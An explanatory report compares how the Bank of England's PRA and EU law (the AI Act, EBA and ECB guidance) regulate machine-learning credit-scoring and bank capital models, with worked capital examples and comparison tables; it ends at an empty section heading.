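# Bank of England and European rules on AI in banking compared

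## How banks use credit models and who supervises them

Banks in the United Kingdom and the European Union use statistical models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and use the estimates to help decide who gets a loan and at what price. Many large banks also use the estimates to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is money from shareholders and other long-term investors that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Most of these models use a method that lenders adopted decades ago. Some banks now supplement or replace it with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which an algorithm infers relationships from past data with few assumptions fixed in advance.

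In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, regulates such models through general principles. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) cover every type of model "regardless of technology". The EU has a law specifically on AI, the AI Act of 2024, which classes AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk and attaches extra duties to it. European bank supervisors separately set conditions for using machine learning in the models that determine how much capital banks must hold.

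### Scorecards and boosted trees

A creditworthiness assessment judges whether a person is able and willing to repay. A credit-scoring model expresses the result as a number, rank or label, using facts from the application and credit record, such as missed payments or existing debts. The score is usually based on a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (Cristescu and Giordano, 2025) lists loan approval, pricing and capital reserves as the decisions that a PD informs.

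The standard method is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of default. A PD of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, and a PD of 6% means odds of 6 to 94. The model starts from a constant, adds one term for each characteristic of the borrower, and converts the sum back into a probability. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how developers turn this into a scorecard. They sort each characteristic into bands, give each band a value that reflects how common it is among past defaulters relative to people who repaid, and multiply that value by a fitted coefficient. Moving from a PD of 3% to 6% adds 0.72 to the log-odds, so a single bad band can move an applicant across a lender's cut-off, and a credit officer can see which band was responsible.

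The additive form has a drawback. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a conventional scorecard gives the same value to using 85% of available credit whether the borrower has fifteen years of clean history or a two-year file and recent missed payments. A developer can add a term for such a combination, but must identify the combination first.

Gradient-boosted decision trees find combinations of borrower characteristics without anyone specifying them in advance. A decision tree sorts borrowers through a series of yes-or-no questions. The boosting algorithm fits a small tree, fits another to the first one's errors, and repeats this up to hundreds of times. The final prediction adds up the results of all the trees. Because one tree can ask about several characteristics in sequence, the effect of heavy borrowing can depend on payment history. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*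 (2025) notes that when each tree may use several characteristics, it is difficult to gauge what any one of them contributes. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) write in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* that there is no coefficient table to hand to a regulator.

How much accuracy a bank gets in return depends heavily on the data. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Kanziga and colleagues use Lessmann and colleagues' 2015 benchmark of 41 methods as their baseline. In that benchmark, methods that combine many models raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. Kanziga and colleagues' own results on a Taiwanese credit-card dataset imply that XGBoost, a widely used boosting program,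 beat logistic regression by nearly 0.06. On East African survey data the advantage was about 0.02, but those models predicted who owned a bank account, not who defaulted.

Cristescu and Giordano found a far larger gap, with XGBoost scoring 0.94 and logistic regression 0.77. They had only 3,364 usable loan records and 300 defaulters, so the benchmark's gap of a few hundredths is probably a better guide for a large lender. Machine learning is not the only way to achieve the gain. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) extends logistic regression to use the whole course of a borrower's past behaviour, and reports performance comparable to XGBoost.

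Developers can explain boosted trees after the fact with tools such as SHAP, the best known, which divides the gap between an applicant's score and a comparison score among the applicant's characteristics. The result depends on the comparison. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the shortfall. Compared with those who had passed with a similar delinquency history, credit use became the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Scorecards also require a choice of comparison, but their points stay the same whichever one the bank chooses. Kanziga and colleagues add that small changes to the input data can materially alter explanations from SHAP and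 similar tools, which is awkward for a bank that has to tell applicants why it declined them.

These difficulties help explain why logistic regression, the industry default since the 1990s, remains the norm in regulated retail lending, according to Kanziga and colleagues. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI and lists credit scoring among the uses. But the 92% includes banks using any kind of AI, even tools that take meeting minutes.

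### One estimate, two uses

A bank offering unsecured personal loans of 10,000 euros might reject anyone whose probability of default (PD) is above 5%. If a borrower defaults, the bank expects to lose 45% of the amount lent, a figure known as the loss given default (LGD). Its expected loss on a loan is PD × LGD × the amount lent. The bank lends to an applicant with a PD of 3% and expects to lose 0.03 × 0.45 × 10,000 = 135 euros, averaged over many such borrowers. It rejects an applicant with a PD of 6%, whose loan would have an expected loss of 270 euros.

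A bank can cover average losses through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital is there for worse years. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the international capital standard behind both the EU and the UK rules, accordingly aims the capital calculation at unexpected losses and treats expected loss separately. For each euro lent, the capital K is:

K = LGD × N( [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R) ) − LGD × PD

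N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R is a correlation that expresses how far borrowers' fortunes move together. The term N(…) gives the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. The formula multiplies that rate by the LGD and takes off the expected loss. For "other retail" loans, which include personal loans but not mortgages or most credit cards, the correlation depends on the PD:

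R = 0.03 × w + 0.16 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−35 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−35))

The rules express the result as a risk weight of 12.5 × K. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013*) sets minimum total capital at 8% of risk-weighted exposures. Because 12.5 × 8% is 1, the minimum capital for the loan is K × 10,000 euros. The PRA's rules from 1 January 2027 use the same formula.

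| | PD of 3% | PD of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Decision with a 5% cut-off | Accept | Reject |
| Correlation R | 0.0755 | 0.0459 |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.2% | 18.0% |
| Loss in that year | 637 euros | 812 euros |
| Expected loss | 135 euros | 270 euros |
| Capital | 502 euros | 542 euros (had the bank lent) |

Doubling the PD from 3% to 6% doubles the expected loss but raises the capital by only 8%. About half of that difference comes from the correlation, R, which falls as the PD rises, on the theory that weak borrowers tend to default more for their own reasons and less because of the economy. If R stayed at 0.0755, the capital at a PD of 6% would be about 772 euros, compared with 1,005 if it doubled. Capital responds more strongly to the PD among safer borrowers. If a model gave our 3% borrower a PD of 1%, the capital would drop from 502 to 366 euros and the expected loss from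 135 to 45.

AUC would not reveal such a mistake if the model made it for every borrower. Dividing every PD by three doesn't change the AUC, because the ranking of borrowers stays the same, but it lowers the bank's capital requirement and puts more applicants below the 5% cut-off. Even if a boosted-tree model ranks borrowers better than the old scorecard, a bank can't safely use it to calculate capital unless its PDs are also at the right level.

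### The IRB approach and the use test

Banks need permission to calculate capital from their own estimates. This method is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, and a model used for it is called an internal model or a capital model. A bank without permission uses the standardised approach, which gives most retail loans a fixed risk weight of 75%. The example loan then requires 600 euros of capital, compared with 502 euros under the IRB approach at a PD of 3%. Across a large loan book, this difference gives banks a strong incentive to use their own models and to make their risk estimates optimistic.

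Much of the rulebook exists to contain that incentive. The PRA requires an IRB bank to show that its rating systems separate good risks from bad and produce accurate estimates, to validate and document them, and to place them under an independent credit risk control unit. A bank applying for permission needs at least three years' experience with broadly compliant systems. The same requirements apply if the bank buys a model from an outside vendor. A bank must also get permission before making a change that cuts risk-weighted exposures by 15% or more on the exposures the model covers, or by 1.5% or more across the bank's credit portfolio. A new model that moved every borrower in the example from 3% to 1% would cut risk-weighted exposures by 27%. The PRA also applies an output floor, with a factor of 72.5%, that limits how far a bank's total modelled requirement can fall below the standardised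 one.

The use test connects the capital model to everyday lending. Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires that the ratings and the default and loss estimates used for capital play "an essential role" in risk management, credit approval and the bank's internal allocation of capital. The PRA keeps the requirement under the same article number. The requirement presumably exists because a model used only to calculate capital could understate the bank's risk for years without consequences for the people who ran it, whereas a bank that also lends on its estimates will lose money if they are too low.

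The PRA's *Use and experience tests* (2024) permits a bank's internal parameters to differ from its capital parameters if the bank can justify the difference. A bank might cite timing, for example, because capital rules base the PD on long-run default rates, while a lending team may care more about the coming year. The bank has less freedom over ranking, because the order in which the capital model places borrowers should play an essential role in the order the bank uses internally. So a bank that approves loans with boosted trees but keeps an old scorecard for capital has to explain the difference. If it uses the new model for both, that model comes under both the capital rules and the rules that protect applicants.

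### The authorities and their aims

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 divides supervision between two regulators. It gives the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) the general objective of promoting the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises, and the PRA decides whether a bank may use a capital model. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Its objectives include an appropriate degree of protection for consumers, so it is mainly responsible for overseeing the treatment of loan applicants. UK equality and data protection law also applies to lending decisions.

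The banking supervision arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and other participating states, while national supervisors oversee smaller banks. The ECB's legal aim as a supervisor is to protect the safety and soundness of banks and the stability of the financial system, which closely resembles the PRA's aim. The ECB (2025) notes in its guide to internal models that EU law requires it to approve a model when the bank meets the requirements, so it cannot refuse one just because it dislikes the technique.

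The European Banking Authority (EBA) is an EU agency that drafts technical standards and issues guidelines for supervisors to apply. It does not approve individual banks' credit models. Its technical standards include rules on when a change to a capital model is material, which are the EU counterpart to the PRA thresholds above.

Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce the AI Act. *High risk ai in banking*, on the industry site banking.vision, reports that the default authority for regulated financial firms is the national financial supervisor, which in Germany is BaFin. Because the Act's purposes include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, the same supervisor can examine a bank's lending under one mandate to protect the bank and another to protect the borrower.

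Prudential supervisors protect the bank and, through it, the depositors, while the AI Act protects the person whom the bank scores. In the example loan, if the borrower's true PD is 6% and the model estimates 3%, the bank makes a loan it meant to refuse, underestimates the expected loss by 135 euros and holds 40 euros too little capital. Prudential supervisors look for this kind of error. If the true PD is 3% and the model estimates 6%, the bank forgoes a little profit and is no less safe, but a creditworthy person goes without a loan. The bank may never discover this second error. As Sudjianto and Burakov observe, lenders usually see repayment only on the accounts they open, so wrongful rejections don't appear in the default statistics.

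A model can improve on average while some applicants do worse. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes 2022 research on mortgage lending in which machine learning predicted default better and expanded credit overall, but could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups. Decisions can also be harder to explain for some groups than for others. Kanziga and colleagues built a model that adds a machine-learning correction to a scorecard. In their East African data, the share of people for whom the correction weighed heavily in the result was 18 percentage points higher among rural people than urban people. The model predicted account ownership, so the figure does not apply to European lending, but the mechanism could. A bank might meet every capital rule while using a model with either problem.

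In the UK, equality law, data protection law and the FCA's conduct rules protect applicants from such harms. Comparing only the PRA's principles with the AI Act would therefore understate that protection.

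## 2021 to 2024: the UK issues principles and the EU passes a law

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that would regulate AI according to its use and class credit scoring as high-risk. The UK authorities began by considering whether they needed new rules. In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published *DP5/22*, a discussion paper on how existing rules applied to AI. They invited views on how those rules might have to change, whether regulators should define AI, and whether each firm should make a senior manager responsible for it.

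Two deputy governors of the Bank, Breeden and Woods (2026), later summarised the replies in a letter to ministers. Many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely. They wanted up-to-date guidance or examples of good practice, and better coordination between regulators at home and abroad. They also worried about the growing use of outside suppliers' models and data. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, called for "pro-innovation, risk-based and outcomes-focused" regulation in *Financial Regulators' Proposed Policymaking Approach to AI/ML*. Most of these comments concern whether lenders can use AI, and much less is said about whether the people they reject have enough protection.

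### The PRA's principles for models

The PRA was already consulting on model risk, the danger of loss or bad decisions from wrong or misused models. It received 26 responses, and 11 of them addressed its question about whether the draft principles missed anything specific to AI. Those 11 broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), the policy statement on the consultation. The PRA issued the final principles as supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They expect a bank to:

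1. identify its models, record them in an inventory and rank them by risk;
2. have its board set limits on model risk and make a senior individual accountable for the controls;
3. develop and use models to set standards, and regularly test their data, assumptions and results;
4. have people independent of the developers validate the models and continue to challenge them;
5. have procedures for adjusting or restricting a model that underperforms.

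A supervisory statement sets out expectations and is not a binding rule. A bank that falls short can expect pressure from its supervisors, and perhaps tougher requirements, but not a fine for breaching SS1/23 itself.

SS1/23 covers UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only those with permission to use an internal model to calculate capital. The PRA had meant to include every bank but narrowed the scope because it had not finished defining the small firms that would get a simpler regime. Other banks must still manage model risk under general rules. The PRA applies the principles across UK groups, so they cover a UK bank's subsidiary in Frankfurt but not a French bank's London branch. Once a bank is in scope, the principles apply to all its models, including a boosted-tree model used only to approve loans and not to calculate capital.

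"Technology-neutral" here means that the PRA didn't need to define AI. It defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into an output. The PRA included qualitative outputs partly to cover machine-learning systems that recommend products.

The same principles can still lead to different levels of scrutiny. If a bank replaces its scorecard for personal loans with boosted trees, the model matters as much to the bank as before because the loans are the same, but its complexity rating will probably rise. When rating complexity, a bank may consider how easily people can predict what the model will do, how well they can understand it in non-technical terms, and whether bias could be present. A higher rating can put the model in a higher tier, which calls for more rigorous and frequent validation. The bank could keep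 the old scorecard as a challenger and compare its results with the new model's. The PRA sets no minimum level of explainability, so a bank may use an opaque model if it can justify the choice and control the risk.

The PRA was more specific about models that recalibrate themselves. It was concerned that many small changes could add up to a large one that nobody had tested. If a model lowered every probability of default by 1% of its value each month, no single step would attract attention, but after two years a borrower who started at 3% would be at about 2.4%. The bank should test material changes that build up over time by comparing the model's output before and after the change with what borrowers did.

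For models bought from vendors, the PRA leaves responsibility with the bank's board and senior management. The bank should make sure that the model has been validated to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data are relevant to its customers, and monitor the model against its own results. Because vendors do not have to reveal proprietary information, the PRA accepts less detailed documentation than for an in-house model, provided it is enough for the bank to validate its own use of the model.

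One named person, or sometimes more than one, is accountable for the whole framework. That person must hold a senior management function, a role that requires the regulator's approval. Respondents to the consultation thought the chief risk officer was the most likely choice. The senior manager can delegate tasks but not accountability, and each model's owner remains responsible for that model. UK regulators can penalise a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a requirement in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. SS1/23 is not itself a requirement, so they could impose this penalty only if the firm broke an underlying rule, such as the one on effective risk management.

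The PRA revised SS1/23 in April 2026 but did not change what it expects on AI. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) add a sentence stating that the expectations are not conditions for approving an internal model. A bank that gets its first permission still has 12 months to comply. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) describes this as a clarification, not a change of policy. The PRA also removed a duplicate exercise, so banks with internal models now assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23 instead of a separate set of principles.

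### How credit scoring became high-risk

The EU wanted one law partly because some member states were already exploring their own. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cites the fragmentation of the single market as a reason for uniform rules. The Commission modelled its 2021 proposal on product-safety law, with duties for the firms that make and use AI but few rights for the people affected. During the negotiations, Parliament pressed for assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights and for a right to an explanation. Both are in the final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

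Credit scoring is in point 5(b) of Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses. According to the Bank of Finland, the point covers AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" or to establish their credit score, except systems used to detect financial fraud. That exception replaced one in the proposal for small providers that built a scoring system for their own use. "Natural persons" includes sole traders but not companies. Credit scoring is listed, according to Recital 58 as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, because a score can determine whether someone gets money, housing or a telephone contract, and a scoring system can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

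The Act exempts some systems on the list from high-risk status if they do only minor or preparatory work. Credit-scoring systems don't normally qualify, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people, and predicting whether a person will repay is profiling.

A lender may still argue that its model is not AI. The definition excludes systems that follow rules written solely by people and includes those that learn from data how to achieve an objective. A logistic regression learns its coefficients from data, which suggests that the definition covers ordinary scorecards. But the recital on the definition describes inference as going beyond "basic data processing", and a lender with a simple scorecard could rely on that phrase. The PRA's broader definition of a model avoids this dispute.

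Recital 58 also states that systems provided for by EU law to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly lists them as low-risk. The use test complicates this for retail lending, because a model that produces the estimates for capital will usually also help to evaluate individual applicants, which point 5(b) covers. A recital can guide how courts read a law but can't override its articles, and point 5(b) contains no exception for capital models. The recital probably helps most with the parts of a capital calculation that aren't used in loan decisions, such as the step that scales PDs to long-run default rates.

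### What the Act requires of a scoring system

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both. If it buys the model, the vendor normally has the provider's duties, whereas SS1/23 puts all the duties on the bank. The Act also covers firms outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU, so a model run in London to score applicants in Dublin is in scope (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

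Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to the applicant's health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than risks to the bank, and test the system against metrics chosen beforehand.

Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, it may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct those biases. Lenders lack repayment data on rejected applicants, which makes this harder.

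The provider must also write technical documentation, keep it for ten years, and build the system to log events automatically. The design must let a person interpret the output, disregard it or stop the system, although the Act does not require a person to make each lending decision. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum AUC or other numerical threshold.

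Before using or selling the system, the provider must have a quality management system and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, by AFME, the trade body for Europe's wholesale financial markets, lists both duties. For credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database.

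A "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new assessment. A provider can therefore plan for regular recalibration in its first assessment and avoid a new one each time. The PRA is stricter on this point because it considers accumulated change, and even planned monthly changes can add up to one that needs testing.

As deployer, the bank must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support the decision. Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Most private companies are exempt from this duty, but those that score credit are not. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm they could suffer, who will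 oversee it, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The right applies when the decision significantly affects the applicant in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide it.

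Providers and deployers that breach their main duties face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provision that sets this ceiling does not list Articles 27 and 86, so penalties for ignoring an impact assessment or refusing an explanation depend more on national law. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

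### UK law that protects the applicant

SS1/23 tells banks to keep "inappropriate bias" out of the data they use to develop models and to comply with data privacy rules, but it treats both as part of controlling model risk and gives applicants no rights. Applicants' rights come from other UK laws, none of which were written for AI.

The FCA's Consumer Duty has applied since July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by avoiding foreseeable harm, and to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others. Refusing someone a loan isn't necessarily a bad outcome, because a loan they can't repay would also harm them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the FCA has made no new rules for AI and relies on existing ones such as the Duty. Customers can't sue a bank for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial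 Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

The Equality Act 2010 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or disability. It also covers indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Boosted trees could do this without receiving ethnicity as an input, by combining postcode, job history and spending patterns into a close substitute for it. The lender has a defence if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and predicting default accurately is an obvious candidate for such an aim. Victims can sue for damages, but they must first produce facts that suggest discrimination, which is hard because applicants usually see only their own results.

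Data protection law requires banks to process personal data fairly and to assess high-risk processing in advance. It also gives people safeguards when a significant decision about them is fully automated, including the chance to contest it and to have a person intervene. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's restrictions on such decisions but kept these safeguards. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, which does not bind UK courts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

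When the European Parliament and Council passed the AI Act, they left EU applicants' existing equality and data protection rights intact. The Act adds to these rights, which resemble the UK's, and the table shows where the UK has a counterpart to each addition.

| AI Act duty | Nearest PRA expectation | Nearest protection in other UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks to people's rights | Manage risks to the bank from models | Consumer Duty: avoid foreseeable harm |
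| Check data for bias | Representative data without "inappropriate bias" | Equality Act; fair processing of personal data |
| Technical documentation | Enough detail for an outside expert to replicate the estimates | Records of data processing |
| Automatic logs | No direct equivalent; performance monitoring | No direct equivalent |
| Human oversight | Expert judgement, with controls on overrides | Human intervention in fully automated decisions |
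| Appropriate, stated accuracy | Performance thresholds set by the bank | Accuracy of personal data |
| Self-assessed conformity | Independent validation inside the bank; yearly self-assessment | None |
| Registration in an EU database | Internal inventory only | None |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Data protection impact assessment |
| Explanation for the applicant | None | Information about fully automated decisions |
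| Fines on the firm | Supervisory pressure; an accountable senior manager | FCA and data protection fines; damages for discrimination |

The PRA's principles match the Act fairly closely on how to build and test a model, and go further on independent validation and personal accountability. The UK has no real counterpart to the Act's public registration or automatic logging. The difference on explanations is narrower but could matter often. Article 86 can apply when a loan officer uses a score to help make the final decision, whereas the UK safeguards are for decisions without meaningful human involvement.

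### Principles or a dedicated law

Supporters of the UK approach argue that principles last longer than detailed rules in a fast-changing field. The EU's experience supports their argument. Its negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which the 2021 proposal had barely addressed. The EU then amended the Act before its duties for credit scoring had applied. The PRA has so far fitted new techniques into SS1/23 without rewriting it. Banks seem content with this, as Breeden and Woods report that most participants at roundtables in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance.

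But the participants all came from regulated firms, which were unlikely to ask for more regulation. An applicant can't enforce SS1/23 or find out whether a bank meets it. Even the PRA expects to see banks' yearly self-assessments only on request. Flexibility can also leave a bank unsure how much explainability is enough, which may be why respondents who saw no barriers still wanted guidance.

The best argument for the AI Act concerns wrongful loan rejections, which banks have little reason to look for and applicants can rarely prove. A law that requires a bank to check for unequal treatment before it starts lending, and to keep records that an authority can inspect, addresses this problem more directly than a right to sue afterwards.

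Critics can reply that the individual rights in the AI Act are weaker than they look. Article 86 entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation, but not to a loan or compensation, and the main reason for a refusal can depend on which other applicants the bank uses for comparison. The provider also certifies its own system. Someone who can prove discrimination has a stronger remedy under the Equality Act than under the AI Act, and careful lenders have to pay for the paperwork as well as careless ones.

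On balance, the Act seems better designed to uncover hidden harm to applicants, provided authorities read what the banks produce. The FCA could close much of the UK's gap through supervision, using the Consumer Duty to demand similar tests of lenders' models without a new law.

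## 2021 to 2025: European supervisors on machine learning and the AI Act

While EU legislators negotiated the AI Act, European bank supervisors considered whether banks could use machine learning in the models that set their capital. The Capital Requirements Regulation does not rule out any technique, but it requires banks to produce plausible and intuitive estimates and to complement statistical models with human judgement. The EBA's *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) asked banks how complex models could meet those requirements. It noted that capital models differed little from those of 15 to 20 years earlier.

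### Why banks kept machine learning out of capital models

The EBA limited the discussion to models that have many parameters, need large amounts of data and can capture non-linear relationships, which excluded ordinary logistic regression. It used decision trees to show how fast complexity grows. A tree that sorts each borrower with two yes-or-no questions can give at most four different predictions, using up to three variables, while one with ten questions per borrower can give 1,024 predictions, using up to 1,023 variables. A bank must document the theory behind a capital model and check that each characteristic affects the rating in line with its economic meaning, which nobody could do by reading through one tree of the larger size, let alone several hundred.

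The EBA's *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023) reports the replies. There were only 14, eight of them from associations, and the EBA warned that they reflected short experience or expectations about future use. Most of the institutions used or intended to use machine learning in their PD models, mainly to rank borrowers rather than to set the level of their PDs. One respondent attributed this to data. A bank can learn to rank borrowers from a few recent years, but it must base the level on long-run default rates, and newer data sources may not go back far enough.

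Banks also used machine learning to support the capital model without using it to produce the rating. They used it to select variables, fill gaps in data and build challenger models. An industry body's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* describes one firm that tested its new PD model for unsecured retail loans against a neural network. Another firm used machine learning to assess the text of large companies' annual reports.

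According to the same response, the main obstacle was proving compliance. Without clear criteria or precedents, firms could not tell whether supervisors would accept a model that had taken years to build. The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC) told the EBA that machine-learning methods are not inherently more complex than traditional ones. That is true of a shallow decision tree, but the EBA had already limited its paper to complex cases.

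The use test, which ties capital ratings to credit approval, may have spread this caution to lending. A bank that doubts it can get boosted trees approved for capital has less reason to build them for lending. The EBA acknowledged in 2021 that the test might hamper machine learning. It cited industry surveys from 2018 and 2019 in which banks had moved the technique away from regulated areas and towards credit monitoring and debt collection. The surveys are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since banks could have moved because those areas offered quicker returns.

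### The EBA's recommendations and the problem of retraining

The EBA recommended that banks avoid complexity that does not significantly improve prediction, and unstructured data, such as free text, when conventional data predict about as well. It did not list acceptable techniques. It said that the staff who develop and validate a model should understand it well enough to judge its economic logic, and that senior managers should at least know which variables drive the ratings. It also recommended that banks test the model on borrowers and periods it was not trained on, because complex models easily learn quirks of the training data that do not recur.

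To explain a model, a bank should measure how the result changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same, and how much weight each characteristic carries overall. This works well for a scorecard but reveals less about boosted trees, where the effect of one characteristic depends on the others. A bank that followed the recommendation exactly could describe every characteristic correctly and still miss the combinations that lead to a particular rejection.

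The EBA was firmest on retraining. It expects a capital model's parameters to be generally stable, because credit risk is not supposed to change often. Banks must assess every update to the rating system under the EU regulation on model changes. A significant change in the ranking of borrowers, or in how exposures are spread across rating grades, counts as material and needs the supervisor's approval. Banks must not split one change into several smaller ones to avoid needing approval. They may let a challenger model retrain itself freely, as long as it does not feed into the capital calculation.

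In the earlier example, a model lowers every PD by 1% of its value each month. Over two years, the capital for the 10,000-euro loan with a starting PD of 3% would fall by only about 4%, from 502 to roughly 480 euros, and the ranking of borrowers would not change. A supervisor who looked only at capital or ranking could miss the drift. The distribution of borrowers across grades would show it more clearly, because borrowers would gradually move into better grades. So for capital models, EU banking law reflects the same concern the PRA has about small changes that add up.

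The industry had told the EBA that updating a capital model more often than every few years did not seem feasible under these rules. The EBA clarified the rules but did not relax them. A bank can therefore use machine learning to design a capital model that then stays fixed, but it would struggle to get approval for one that keeps learning.

### The ECB's guide to internal models

The ECB (2025) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025, after banks had asked for clarification. The guide sets out how the ECB interprets the law when it examines the banks it supervises directly. Those banks used internal models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted exposures for credit risk in June 2024. The ECB wanted models to be adequately explainable and their performance to justify their complexity. It discussed the main changes with banks at virtual roundtables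 in late 2024 instead of holding a public consultation.

The consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026) summarises the section. The section applies in proportion to a model's complexity and role, so a bank that uses machine learning only to clean data faces lighter expectations than one that uses it to rate borrowers. Banks must check their input data for missing values and sources of bias, justify the model's design and test it on independent samples.

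They must also record details such as the order of the data and the random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Many training algorithms make such choices, so two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. One run might give an applicant a PD of 4.9% and another 5.1%, on opposite sides of a 5% cut-off. The bank's validators should check how much the results depend on this randomness and whether the model is more complex than it needs to be.

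The ECB treats explanation tools as models. A bank must document their limitations, fit its explanations to the people who will use them, and assess the tools at least once a year. These requirements are a sensible response to the weakness described earlier, that SHAP's explanation of a rejection can change with the comparison group. An annual assessment should at least make the bank choose a comparison group deliberately, though it won't settle which one is right.

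Staff who override a model's rating must justify doing so, and the bank must monitor how often it happens. This matters more when a model has many inputs, because a loan officer may mark an applicant down for something the model has already counted. Internal auditors should normally plan a detailed review of complex or frequently changing models every year.

The regulation that the EBA explained in 2023 remains the main constraint on retraining. The ECB adds that banks should account for the risks of machine learning in how they manage model changes. It normally expects banks to put any material change to a capital model into use within three months of getting permission.

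The stricter expectations do not apply to generalised linear models such as logistic regression, so banks that use only logistic regression avoid them. The ECB updated the guide in June 2026, but only to remove material on credit conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting. Management Solutions confirms that the expectations on machine learning remain in place.

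### How specific each side is

The PRA and the European supervisors both allow machine learning in capital models, and neither publishes a list of approved techniques. The European texts are more detailed, but SS1/23 covers more of a bank's models.

| | PRA's SS1/23 | EBA recommendations and ECB guide |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All models at banks with permission to use an internal model | Capital models |
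| Treatment of machine learning | The same principles as for any model, with some points on complexity and recalibration | Specific expectations for complex, non-linear models |
| Explainability | Part of the complexity rating; no minimum level | "Adequate"; explanation tools assessed at least yearly |
| Complexity | More scrutiny as complexity rises | Performance must justify it |
| Retraining | Test changes that build up over time | Assess every update; supervisor approves material ones |

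The difference in the last row is smaller than it looks, because UK banks also need permission for material changes to capital models under the PRA's separate capital rules. The ECB gives banks more guidance on explainability, but supervisors still decide whether a model is "adequately explainable". A bank planning a boosted-tree capital model would learn more from the European texts about which tests to run and what to record, but neither side's texts specify how much extra accuracy is needed to offset a given loss of transparency.

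In the UK, SS1/23 covers models that a bank uses only to approve loans. In the euro area, the ECB's expectations on machine learning do not apply directly to such models, although general rules on governance and lending do. The AI Act is meant to cover these models.

### How the Act reaches capital models

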